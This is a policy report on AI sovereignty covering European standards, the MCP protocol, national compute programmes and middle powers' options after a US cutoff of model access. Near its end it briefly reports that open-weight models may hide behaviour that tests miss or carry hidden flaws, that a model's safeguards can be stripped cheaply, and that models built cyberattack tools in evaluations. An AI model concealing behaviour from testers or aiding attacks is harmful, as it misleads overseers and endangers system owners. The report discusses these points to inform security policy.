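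The EU's influence comes from its market, because a company in California or Shenzhen that wants to sell high-risk AI in Europe has a strong reason to follow a European standard. Outsiders can influence that standard through ISO and IEC, because European standards bodies often adopt international texts, as they did in 2024 with ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk management. A vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told People's Daily that EU institutions had also adopted a Chinese-led data standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as an important reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. That standard did not give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act in October 2026, when only EN 18286 did, though engineers may well consult it.

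CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so it is important to know who writes their standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the AI committee. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

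### How one agent protocol spread

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect AI models to outside tools without a vote in ISO, IEC or the ITU. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as an open specification with free code. Until then, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each combination of application and tool. Ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs one, for a total of 110.

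A company that offers a tool, such as a calendar, runs a small program called an MCP server. The server gives the AI application a list of what the tool can do and what information each action needs. When the model chooses an action, the application sends a request in a fixed format, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by its rival Anthropic, in March 2025. Google and Microsoft followed within about two months, and Alibaba and Baidu began supporting it that spring. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers. It then gave MCP to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, which manages open-source projects. This gave rivals less reason to fear that Anthropic would change the protocol for its own benefit.

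MCP moved to a shared industry foundation 13 months after its release, while ISO/IEC 5259-4 took about four years to go from ballot to publication. NIST announced its initiative 15 months after MCP's release, and China released its agent standards 20 months after. The Chinese standards are meant to be compatible with existing protocols, which suggests that their drafters saw little chance of replacing them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents pass work to one another, similarly moved from the company to the Linux Foundation in 2025.

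MCP relies on earlier work by standards committees. It uses web protocols that the IETF standardised long ago, and its developers built on OAuth, another IETF technology, when they added a common way to authorise access in March 2025. Formal bodies may also have more influence over agent identity and security, because banks and governments will want to know who is responsible for an agent's actions, and one successful protocol cannot settle that.

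Standards can also fail when they require more than existing products can do. In April 2026, Chinese experts reviewed a draft standard for a single programming model that would work on different companies' AI chips. It could have made Nvidia's CUDA software easier to replace, but the response was overwhelmingly negative because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements, according to SESEC.

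The success of MCP gives American companies influence, but the US government gains little that it could withhold from other countries. When the government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the order covered only the model, so developers abroad could keep using the protocol with other models.

### Singapore and other small states

Singapore's market is too small for it to make foreign companies follow its rules by threatening to shut them out. Its main method has been publishing practical guidance early and making it easy to use. It introduced AI Verify, a set of tests for AI systems, in 2022 and released the software as open source a year later. In October 2023, Singapore and NIST published a document that matched AI Verify's tests with NIST's framework for managing AI risk, so that a company could use much of the same work for both. In January 2026, Singapore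 issued a governance framework for AI agents, a month before NIST announced its initiative on agents.

Singapore also exerts influence through ASEAN, whose voluntary 2024 guide to AI governance draws heavily on Singapore's earlier framework. This is probably its clearest success, since the regional guide reaches hundreds of millions more people than Singapore's own rules. In 2020 Singapore signed a digital trade agreement with Chile and New Zealand that encourages compatible approaches to AI governance. None of these texts binds companies, so their influence depends on whether regulators and buyers use them.

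In ISO and IEC, Singapore has one vote, the same as China or the United States, but a small country can gain more influence by providing a convenor or an editor. In 2024, Ireland held both the convenorship and the secretariat of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, a subject close to what regulators want to control. Size alone does not bring such posts. India ranked third in the world for scientific and engineering articles in 2022, but in 2024 it held only 24 leadership posts at ISO and no secretariats at IEC, according to the United States Studies Centre.

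## National computing and model programmes outside the US and China

Many other governments are paying for their own AI computing sites and models. The EU has the largest programme, with seven "gigafactories" planned. Japan has announced a single site that would exceed the minimum size the EU requires of any gigafactory. None of these sites was running in late 2026. Existing public capacity was much smaller and ran almost entirely on American chips.

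### The EU's gigafactory tender

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which was to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories (Digital Watch, *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*). On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that it was offering €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

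Private consortia will have to finance and build the gigafactories. The EU and its member states will buy computing time from each one for five years, starting when it passes a technical audit. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, estimates that a gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion or more. EU payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must at least match them, so public purchases could cover about a third of the equipment cost. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, but a consortium has to raise billions before it receives any public money.

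The sizes in the table are minimums, in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Size in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Size in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Most EU money in the second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU's share for all seven AI gigafactory sites is €5 billion, but only the €1 billion for the first phase is secure. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, as the think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). With matching money from member states, about €2 billion of the €10 billion total is therefore secure.

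### How many chips a gigafactory needs

Press reports said that each gigafactory would hold at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The tender requires far fewer, because it counts in H100 equivalents and gives newer chips a higher score. The score combines a chip's speed at several levels of numerical precision with its memory bandwidth. Calculations with 4-bit numbers make up 22.5% of the weighting, and the H100 earns nothing for them because it does not support them. One of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, installed in a full rack, counts as 7.26 H100s:

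- medium site: 75,000 ÷ 7.26 ≈ 10,300 Rubins
- large site: 100,000 ÷ 7.26 ≈ 13,800 Rubins

A medium site could open with only 3,400 Rubins, or 48 standard racks.

At their minimum final sizes, the seven gigafactories would have a combined 600,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million. But Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100s, while under the EU's index it is worth up to 4.55. If Colossus 2 contains mainly Blackwell chips, the seven gigafactories combined would have only about a third of its computing power as measured by the EU's index.

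The finished sites may be larger than the minimum. The tender specifies 120 megawatts of power for a medium site, unless the bidder can justify less. Japan's planned site would run 27,500 Rubin chips on 140 megawatts, and at that ratio 120 megawatts would be enough for about 23,600. Bidders also earn extra points for larger sites, up to 100,000 H100 equivalents for a medium site and 200,000 for a large one, but they receive no extra money for the added size.

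### Delays, bidders and existing capacity

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the European Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders often wait until the last few days and 76 groups had submitted informal proposals in 2025.

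The second delay points more clearly to a funding problem. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Eighteen states had signed the joint purchasing agreement by July, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported, but some evidently had not yet secured the money.

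One bidder, a group made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, plans to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The tender gives credit for serving several countries, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents, and smaller sites earn no points for size. Such a network would be better suited to serving users than to training one large model.

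In July, EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). That would mean opening by the second half of 2028 at the latest, though the extended deadline may delay the medium sites. If the size of the world's largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about ten times as large at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026.

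For now, EU-funded computing consists of 19 much smaller "AI factories", which cost €2.6 billion according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). The most powerful one uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 H100 equivalents that also serves other sciences. Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer of the same class, is not due until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

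### Who would control the gigafactories

A company under European control must lead each consortium, and staff in the EU must run the critical systems. The tender also calls for European cloud and AI software within four years of opening. It encourages but does not require European chips, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, expects the chips to come from America. One consortium, AETHER, has proposed using processors from two European companies, Axelera and SiPearl, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). But Axelera's chips are for running models, and SiPearl makes general-purpose processors, so neither company can replace Nvidia for training.

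The tender's largest exception lets cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon rent capacity as "anchor customers" and provide their own services on it without meeting most of the sovereignty conditions, though the site must still screen the final users. Open Future objects that these are the companies the EU wants to depend on less. The exception exists because investors are unlikely to finance a €5 billion site without large customers, and Europe has few of its own. Its effect on European control depends on how much of a site the American companies rent. If they rent most of it, Europe gains a data centre on its territory but little new capacity for its own developers.

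Energy is under European control but expensive. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. The high price matters more for serving users, which uses power for as long as the service runs, than for a training run that lasts a few months.

### Mistral

The French company Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of large models. McNeil writes that it runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, near Paris, but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to equip the site with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s. By the EU's index, these equal about 63,000 H100s, more than two and a half times JUPITER's capacity. This private site could therefore have computing power not far below the final minimum for a medium gigafactory years before the first gigafactory opens.

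Mistral's investors include the Dutch company ASML, which put in €1.3 billion in September 2025, as well as Nvidia and several American funds. Mistral controls its own models and publishes the weights of many of them, so customers can keep using those models whatever happens to the company. It depends on American suppliers mainly for new chips.

Lack of chips explains only part of Mistral's lag. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, more than the 2,048 weaker H800s that DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier, so it could obtain enough chips for a single training run on DeepSeek's scale. American companies have far more computing power for experiments and more money for staff, which may matter more. The Commission is trying to help through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU,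 2026).

### The gap in spending

The €30 billion that the Commission hopes to mobilise for gigafactories is about $34 billion, according to DW (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and Oracle's plans bring the total to more than $700 billion:

$34 billion ÷ $700 billion ≈ 5%

The European total is about 5% of what five American companies expected to spend in one year, and Europe would spend it over several years. The roughly €2 billion of firm public money is slightly more than those companies expected to spend in a day.

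The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the United States and Europe. The American figure covers investment worldwide, including data centres in Europe, and some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses and delivery. But those European data centres would belong to American companies, so they do little to reduce the dependence that the gigafactories are meant to address.

### Japan: Noetra and Rapidus

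Japan has concentrated its money on one company, Noetra, which is to build an AI model for robots. Dozens of companies, including Sony, SoftBank and NEC, helped set it up. The government has allocated it ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, puts the whole project at $6 billion.

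Noetra plans to install 27,500 Rubin chips in 382 racks at a 140-megawatt site, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. By the EU's index, that is about 200,000 H100 equivalents, twice the final minimum for a large gigafactory and almost as much as all seven together must have in their first phase. It is still small compared with Microsoft's plans for data centres that can hold hundreds of thousands of such chips, as 万 notes in *据报道，日本将采购27,500枚英伟达Rubin芯片，用于建设机器人AI系统*. In July 2026 the purchase was still only planned, but Noetra had begun research on the model, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*.

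The choice of robots suits Japan, whose manufacturers have long experience with industrial robots and whose factories can supply data on movement and assembly that American chatbot companies lack. But Noetra will depend heavily on one American supplier, Nvidia, which is to provide the AI chips, the 13,750 central processors and the network that connects them, according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (2026).

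Rapidus is Japan's attempt to make advanced chips itself. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and it aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. In late 2025 the government planned total support of about ¥2.9 trillion. Rapidus has licensed its process from the American company IBM and uses ASML's lithography machines, so its success would make Japan less dependent on TSMC but would not give it a fully domestic supply chain.

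After making working transistors, Rapidus still has to make whole wafers with few defects and persuade chip designers to adapt their products to an untested process. Even if it meets its schedule, it will be about two years behind TSMC.

### South Korea's model competition

South Korea is spending public money on a contest between model developers. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. The teams receive computing power, data and help with recruitment. The ministry planned to compare their models about every six months and reduce the field to two by 2027. The goal is a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones.

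In the first round, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' assessments for 25. LG came first with about 90 points. Naver Cloud and NC AI dropped out, Naver because its model used an image-processing component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry defined sovereignty strictly and required teams to train their models from scratch. A country that wants to learn how to build models has a reason to insist on this, even though many users would not care where a component came from. The ministry later added another team, Motif Technologies.

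LG's model, K-EXAONE, ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models that January on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored 32, while the best American model scored about 50. That is a good result for a five-month-old project, but well short of the 95% goal on that measure. The contest also produced several usable models, whereas a programme that backs a single company can end up with none.

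South Korea has far more hardware on order than in use. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for government use and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The government's first purchase was roughly 13,000 chips for 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion).

### India, Britain and Canada

India subsidises access to chips that private companies own. Its government approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and by early 2026 the programme offered some 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. One of its users, the start-up Sarvam, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. They are small by frontier standards, but Sarvam designed them for Indian languages, which larger foreign models often handle less well.

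Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. It has been running since July 2025. The British government plans to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Canada announced a C$2 billion computing strategy in 2024, which includes C$240 million for the Canadian model developer Cohere to buy computing power. Cohere agreed to use a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

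### Foreign control, layer by layer

| Programme | Chips | Cloud software or operator | Model | Ownership | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Mostly American | European software due within four years of opening | European or foreign | European lead company, foreign partners allowed | European, expensive |
| Mistral | American | French | French | French company, some foreign investors | French |
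| Noetra | American | Nvidia's chip software | Japanese | Japanese | Mostly imported fuel |
| Korean project | American, with Korean memory | Mainly Korean | Korean | Korean | Mostly imported fuel |
| IndiaAI | Mostly American | Indian providers | Indian or foreign | Private companies | Mostly Indian coal |
| Isambard-AI | American | British university | Users' choice | British public sector | British grid |
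| Cohere | American | American operator | Canadian | Canadian company, some foreign investors | Canadian |

All seven depend on American chip designs. Washington could block new chips or spare parts, but installed chips would remain usable until they failed or became outdated. Access to a rented American model can end faster, as it did in June 2026, when the US government cut it off within hours.

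### What a national cluster can do

DeepSeek's training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and is a rough unit for comparing clusters. The table shows how many such runs each cluster could complete in 90 days if performance grew in proportion to the EU's index.

| Cluster | Status in late 2026 | H100 equivalents | V3-sized runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Running | 5,400 | 4 |
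| JUPITER | Running | 24,000 | 19 |
| Mistral's 13,800 GB300s | Financed in March 2026 | 63,000 | 48 |
| Medium gigafactory, final minimum | Planned | 75,000 | 58 |
| Noetra | Planned | 200,000 | 154 |

Real runs would achieve less, because large clusters lose time to failures and communication. Even so, Noetra's site could in principle use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model in three months. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A cluster of 10,000 to 30,000 of the newest chips is therefore large enough to train a strong general model, but too small to keep up with companies that have many times more chips for experiments.

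Serving users on a national scale is harder. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that about 1,800 H800 chips had produced 168 billion tokens, or word fragments, of answers in a day. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would produce about 930 billion a day, enough for 93 million people if each read 10,000 tokens. A software agent that works for hours might produce a million tokens, so the same chips could run fewer than a million such agents a day.

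With 30,000 Rubin chips, the number of agents rises to about 20 million, enough for one in ten workers in the EU. The seven gigafactories would have roughly the same capacity in their first phase, but other customers would use much of it. V3 is also small by late 2026 standards, and a larger model would serve fewer people with the same chips. Noetra may need less data-centre capacity per user, because robots can run small models on their own processors once the large cluster has trained them.

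## What middle powers can realistically do

Middle powers are states with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China across all of AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) sets out four strategies for them: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge between suppliers. Four months after its publication, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Other proposals include negotiated imports, joint public purchasing and a shared laboratory for frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

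In a hypothetical case, hospitals in a European state of 10 million people rent an American model over the internet to summarise patient records, draft discharge letters and check prescriptions. One Friday evening the US government suspends foreign access, and on Saturday morning the model does not respond. Doctors can still treat patients, but paperwork quickly piles up because the hospitals have cut clerical staff.

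### Specialising

Chatham House advises governments that choose to specialise to invest in one or two industries where they already have an advantage, and to stop foreign buyers from acquiring the key companies. Governments can then trade what those companies make for long-term access to models or computing power. ASML and TSMC show how valuable such a position can be, but TSMC has been building its position since 1987. Nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s, so a state with no obvious candidate would risk billions on a guess.

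Having a company as important as ASML would not protect a state from suddenly losing access to American AI models. The June 2026 order applied to the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as it did to every other foreign country. A government could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or memory, but this would take months to reduce American computing power, and Washington could retaliate against the same companies. A strong position in the supply chain is more useful before a crisis, when the government can ask for guaranteed access in return for supplies.

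### Aligning and importing on negotiated terms

Aligning with the United States is quicker and costs little at first. The UAE obtained American chips and data centres by pledging investment and breaking with Chinese suppliers, but few European states have as much capital or spare energy to bargain with. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a state has a written agreement on access and the conditions for suspending it, and enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse. An aligned state loses access to some Chinese technology, and Beijing may restrict its mineral supplies, as it did to Japan.

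Leicht makes a detailed case for importing frontier AI. He argues that middle powers cannot catch up by building their own, because even their most ambitious projects aim to match the computing power that America had a year earlier. Governments should instead sign framework agreements with several American developers, covering public services and setting terms for private customers. Leicht separates three risks, which need different protection:

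- **Higher prices.** Software that works with several models lets a hospital change supplier.
- **Shortages.** A developer may move scarce chips from foreign customers to its own training runs. Contracts with data centres in several countries spread this risk, and domestic capacity reduces it further.
- **A complete cutoff.** No agreement removes this risk. Secure domestic data centres can protect national security uses, and allies can jointly keep a company such as Mistral as a fallback.

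The hospitals face a complete cutoff, and an ordinary contract would not help them. In such a case, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the supplier does not deliver because the law forbids it, not because the supplier has failed. They advise dependent states to seek assurances from the US government, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

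Those assurances would be worth having, but Britain asked for an exemption in June and Washington refused. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

### Putting AI to use

Some authors think governments worry too much about who builds the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. It predicts that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI already available to them.

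This argument is persuasive about where most of the benefits are. A hospital gains nothing from a national model that its staff do not use, and a state can start deploying AI immediately, with Washington's approval if it buys American systems. But successful deployment makes a cutoff more damaging. Hospitals that relied on a model to draft nine letters in ten would struggle within a day of losing it, though they would hardly notice if it had drafted only one in ten. The Tony Blair Institute therefore wants some domestic computing power for critical services such as health care, although it thinks governments often overstate how much they need.

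### Hedging with a tested fallback

A state can hedge by combining suppliers so that it can replace any one of them. Chatham House's examples are Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to make different systems work together. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping one open-weight model as a fallback, ideally in a domestic data centre.

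In June 2026, even a modest backup plan would have worked, because the order covered only two models, both from Anthropic. A hospital could have switched to one of the company's older models, or to a second American supplier if it had one. But a broader order could cover every recent American model, and then only a model stored inside the hospital's own country would keep working.

To switch quickly, the hospitals need software between their applications and the models. When the American service stops responding, this software sends requests to the domestic servers instead. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so staff must test the fallback model on past cases and adjust it before an outage. Some medical uses may also need a regulator's approval before a hospital can change the model.

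The computing power required is modest. DeepSeek's figures from early 2025 imply that one H800 chip can produce about 93 million tokens a day. Suppose that 100,000 hospital staff each need 50,000 tokens a day:

100,000 × 50,000 ÷ 93 million ≈ 54 chips

If peak demand is four times the average, the hospitals need about 215 chips to run DeepSeek's V3. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters, so it would need roughly 900. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost $36 million, or $72 million for two sites, plus servers and buildings. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly estimate that domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

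One national service makes more sense than separate ones because Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips, too many for most hospitals. The state could probably have one running within a year or two. The US government would have little reason to object to a fallback that runs on American chips, unless the model is Chinese.

### Chinese open-weight models as the fallback

Chinese open-weight models are cheap and close to the frontier, and the hospitals could keep using any copy they had already downloaded. Brookings observes that the models' low price also weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

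Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two US House committees, consider these models a trap. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced their joint report on 20 November 2026. In the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee compare the models with cheap Chinese network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. A model may be even harder to trace because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

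The two committees also warn that Chinese models may pose security risks because they may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and because their developers increasingly answer to Beijing. According to the report, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

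The report examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. None of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The best-developed counterarguments predate the report. In July, when Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary country controls or operates remotely, but opposed such rules for public weights that Americans run themselves, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues.

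Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were lobbying for the opposite position that week, sell access to closed ones.

Some of the committees' warnings apply to the hospitals more than others. A model on an isolated server cannot send patient records to China. It could still contain a hidden flaw, so the hospitals should let it draft text for staff to check but not let it run code or change records. Attackers are a danger whether or not the hospitals use the model. Dependence is a smaller problem for a fallback than for a system in daily use, because the hospitals can replace a fallback before they need it.

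The American reaction could be a bigger obstacle. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report also recommends working with allies on lasting rules, so Washington might ask a European government to remove Chinese models from its hospitals. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state's main supplier and its fallback could then both depend on American decisions.

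The state can avoid much of this argument by choosing an open-weight model from elsewhere. By Raschka's measure, choosing Amazon's Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro would add less than three months to the lag, and the US government would find it just as hard to cut off access to a downloaded copy. Mistral and South Korean developers also offer open-weight models.

### Buying together

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", under which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing sites. Each country would keep control over how it uses the results. These countries would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where buyers care who operates a system and under which country's law. Brookings advises against competing on price, because China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024.

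Governments would create the demand by committing part of their purchasing in advance. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they reserved 1% of that, suppliers would have €20 billion in orders every year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Companies could borrow against these orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid in Europe, and European suppliers could bid in Japan and South Korea.

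Brookings' plan would tie members' rights to their contributions and require a supermajority for large decisions, so that no single country could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital and clear responsibility for delivering a product, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no serious competitor to the American companies. It suggests starting with one joint project built around Noetra's work on AI for robots.

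The full effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings says existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Advance orders would help close that gap, but a hospital that has to buy a more expensive system has less to spend on nurses. World trade rules also restrict preferences for suppliers from particular countries, with exceptions for security. Brookings says Washington might respond with tariffs, conditions on chip licences or pressure through military alliances.

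The plan would take years to help the hospitals, because Noetra aims to have a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Expertise in robots would also be of little use for discharge letters. But Brookings also proposes letting members adapt foreign open-weight models where that is cheap and secure, so a European company with guaranteed orders could run the hospitals' fallback long before those models are ready.

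### A joint frontier laboratory

More ambitiously, middle powers could build a frontier model together. If they owned the model and the data centres, the US government could not switch off the AI service their hospitals use. Published proposals for such a model differ greatly in scale.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, consider a partnership feasible. They estimate that a leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025 and that the cost grows 2.4-fold each year:

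$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion in 2028

A leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion by then. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting smaller, by combining national laboratories and companies into one business that first builds demand for existing open models. Leicht's *The Moonshot*, which he wrote just after the June suspension, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years.

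| Proposal | First members | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers with AI expertise | A few core sites, with costs and licensing rights shared among members |
| Tan and colleagues | Four national laboratories or companies | One company for shared models, with national bodies adapting and running them |
| Leicht | The EU, Canada and Australia | A company run by its founders, with a senior envoy from each government |

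The estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of one training run and one cluster, but note that leading laboratories may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht estimates the cost of building a whole company and maintaining political support for it. He puts about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres at $275–300 billion. He adds $25 billion for temporary computing power, $13 billion for energy, $65 billion for staff, $25 billion to buy existing companies and $3 billion for foreign coding agents. Another $80 billion would go to energy subsidies and other payments to keep the support of voters and industries. The total is $486–511 billion.

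Leicht calls his figures rough, but their scale is plausible. The cost comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend in 2026. His 3 million chips would equal about 7.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's measure. The G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 in October 2025, according to data that Abecassis and colleagues cite, though the data omit many clusters.

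Researchers may be as hard to secure as chips. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who settled in California long ago, so it shows how many researchers a joint laboratory might attract rather than how many it already has. Leicht proposes paying senior researchers $5–8 million a year and compensating them for the shares they give up when they leave American companies.

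The laboratory would also need American chips, which Washington could refuse to license. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States blocked the chips. He hopes Nvidia would lobby for them to protect its own supplies. But Washington could offer individual members better terms if they left, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The shield would also use up leverage that members could otherwise use to negotiate access agreements. Brookings opposes such threats.

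*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project that middle powers could join. The paper estimates that a frontier training run will cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and that the computing cluster will cost about ten times as much. Members would share the expense, but their hospitals and other services that use the AI would still depend on decisions in Washington.

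France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch a smaller effort in early 2026, a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative focused on reliable models. CFG's paper *Frontier AI initiative* urges it to avoid making decisions by consensus, which has slowed earlier European projects. Leicht thinks the initiative was a good idea that the Commission weakened, and that a half-sized attempt to reach the frontier would only produce another company that lags behind the leaders.

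If the EU, Canada and Australia split the cost of Leicht's $500 billion laboratory by population, the state with the hospitals would pay about $9.6 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of a fallback. Leicht thinks the laboratory might have a frontier model two years after its launch. Reed, who interviewed him, reports that he expects each six-month delay to add about $100 billion to the cost. Leicht does not expect governments to attempt the project.

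### Whether near-frontier models are good enough

The choice between these strategies depends largely on how much a country loses by using models a few months behind the best. If it loses little, a cheap fallback provides most of the security it needs. If it loses a lot, it has to secure access to frontier models or help build one.

Leicht argues that small differences could become decisive. Financial traders already spend heavily to gain microseconds, and he expects AI to make competition as tight in other industries. Governments would have to handle a flood of filings and legal challenges written by better models than their own. Defenders would face attackers using stolen or open models close to the frontier. In his institute's paper, Tony Blair similarly calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

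Brookings replies, in effect, that in critical services an operator's data, reliability and legal control matter more than model quality. Tan and colleagues think plenty of open models are good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski take a middle position. They think much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model, but they call a capability that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity".

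Cybersecurity provides some of the clearest evidence that a short lag can matter. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 against leading closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control achieved through 41 software flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
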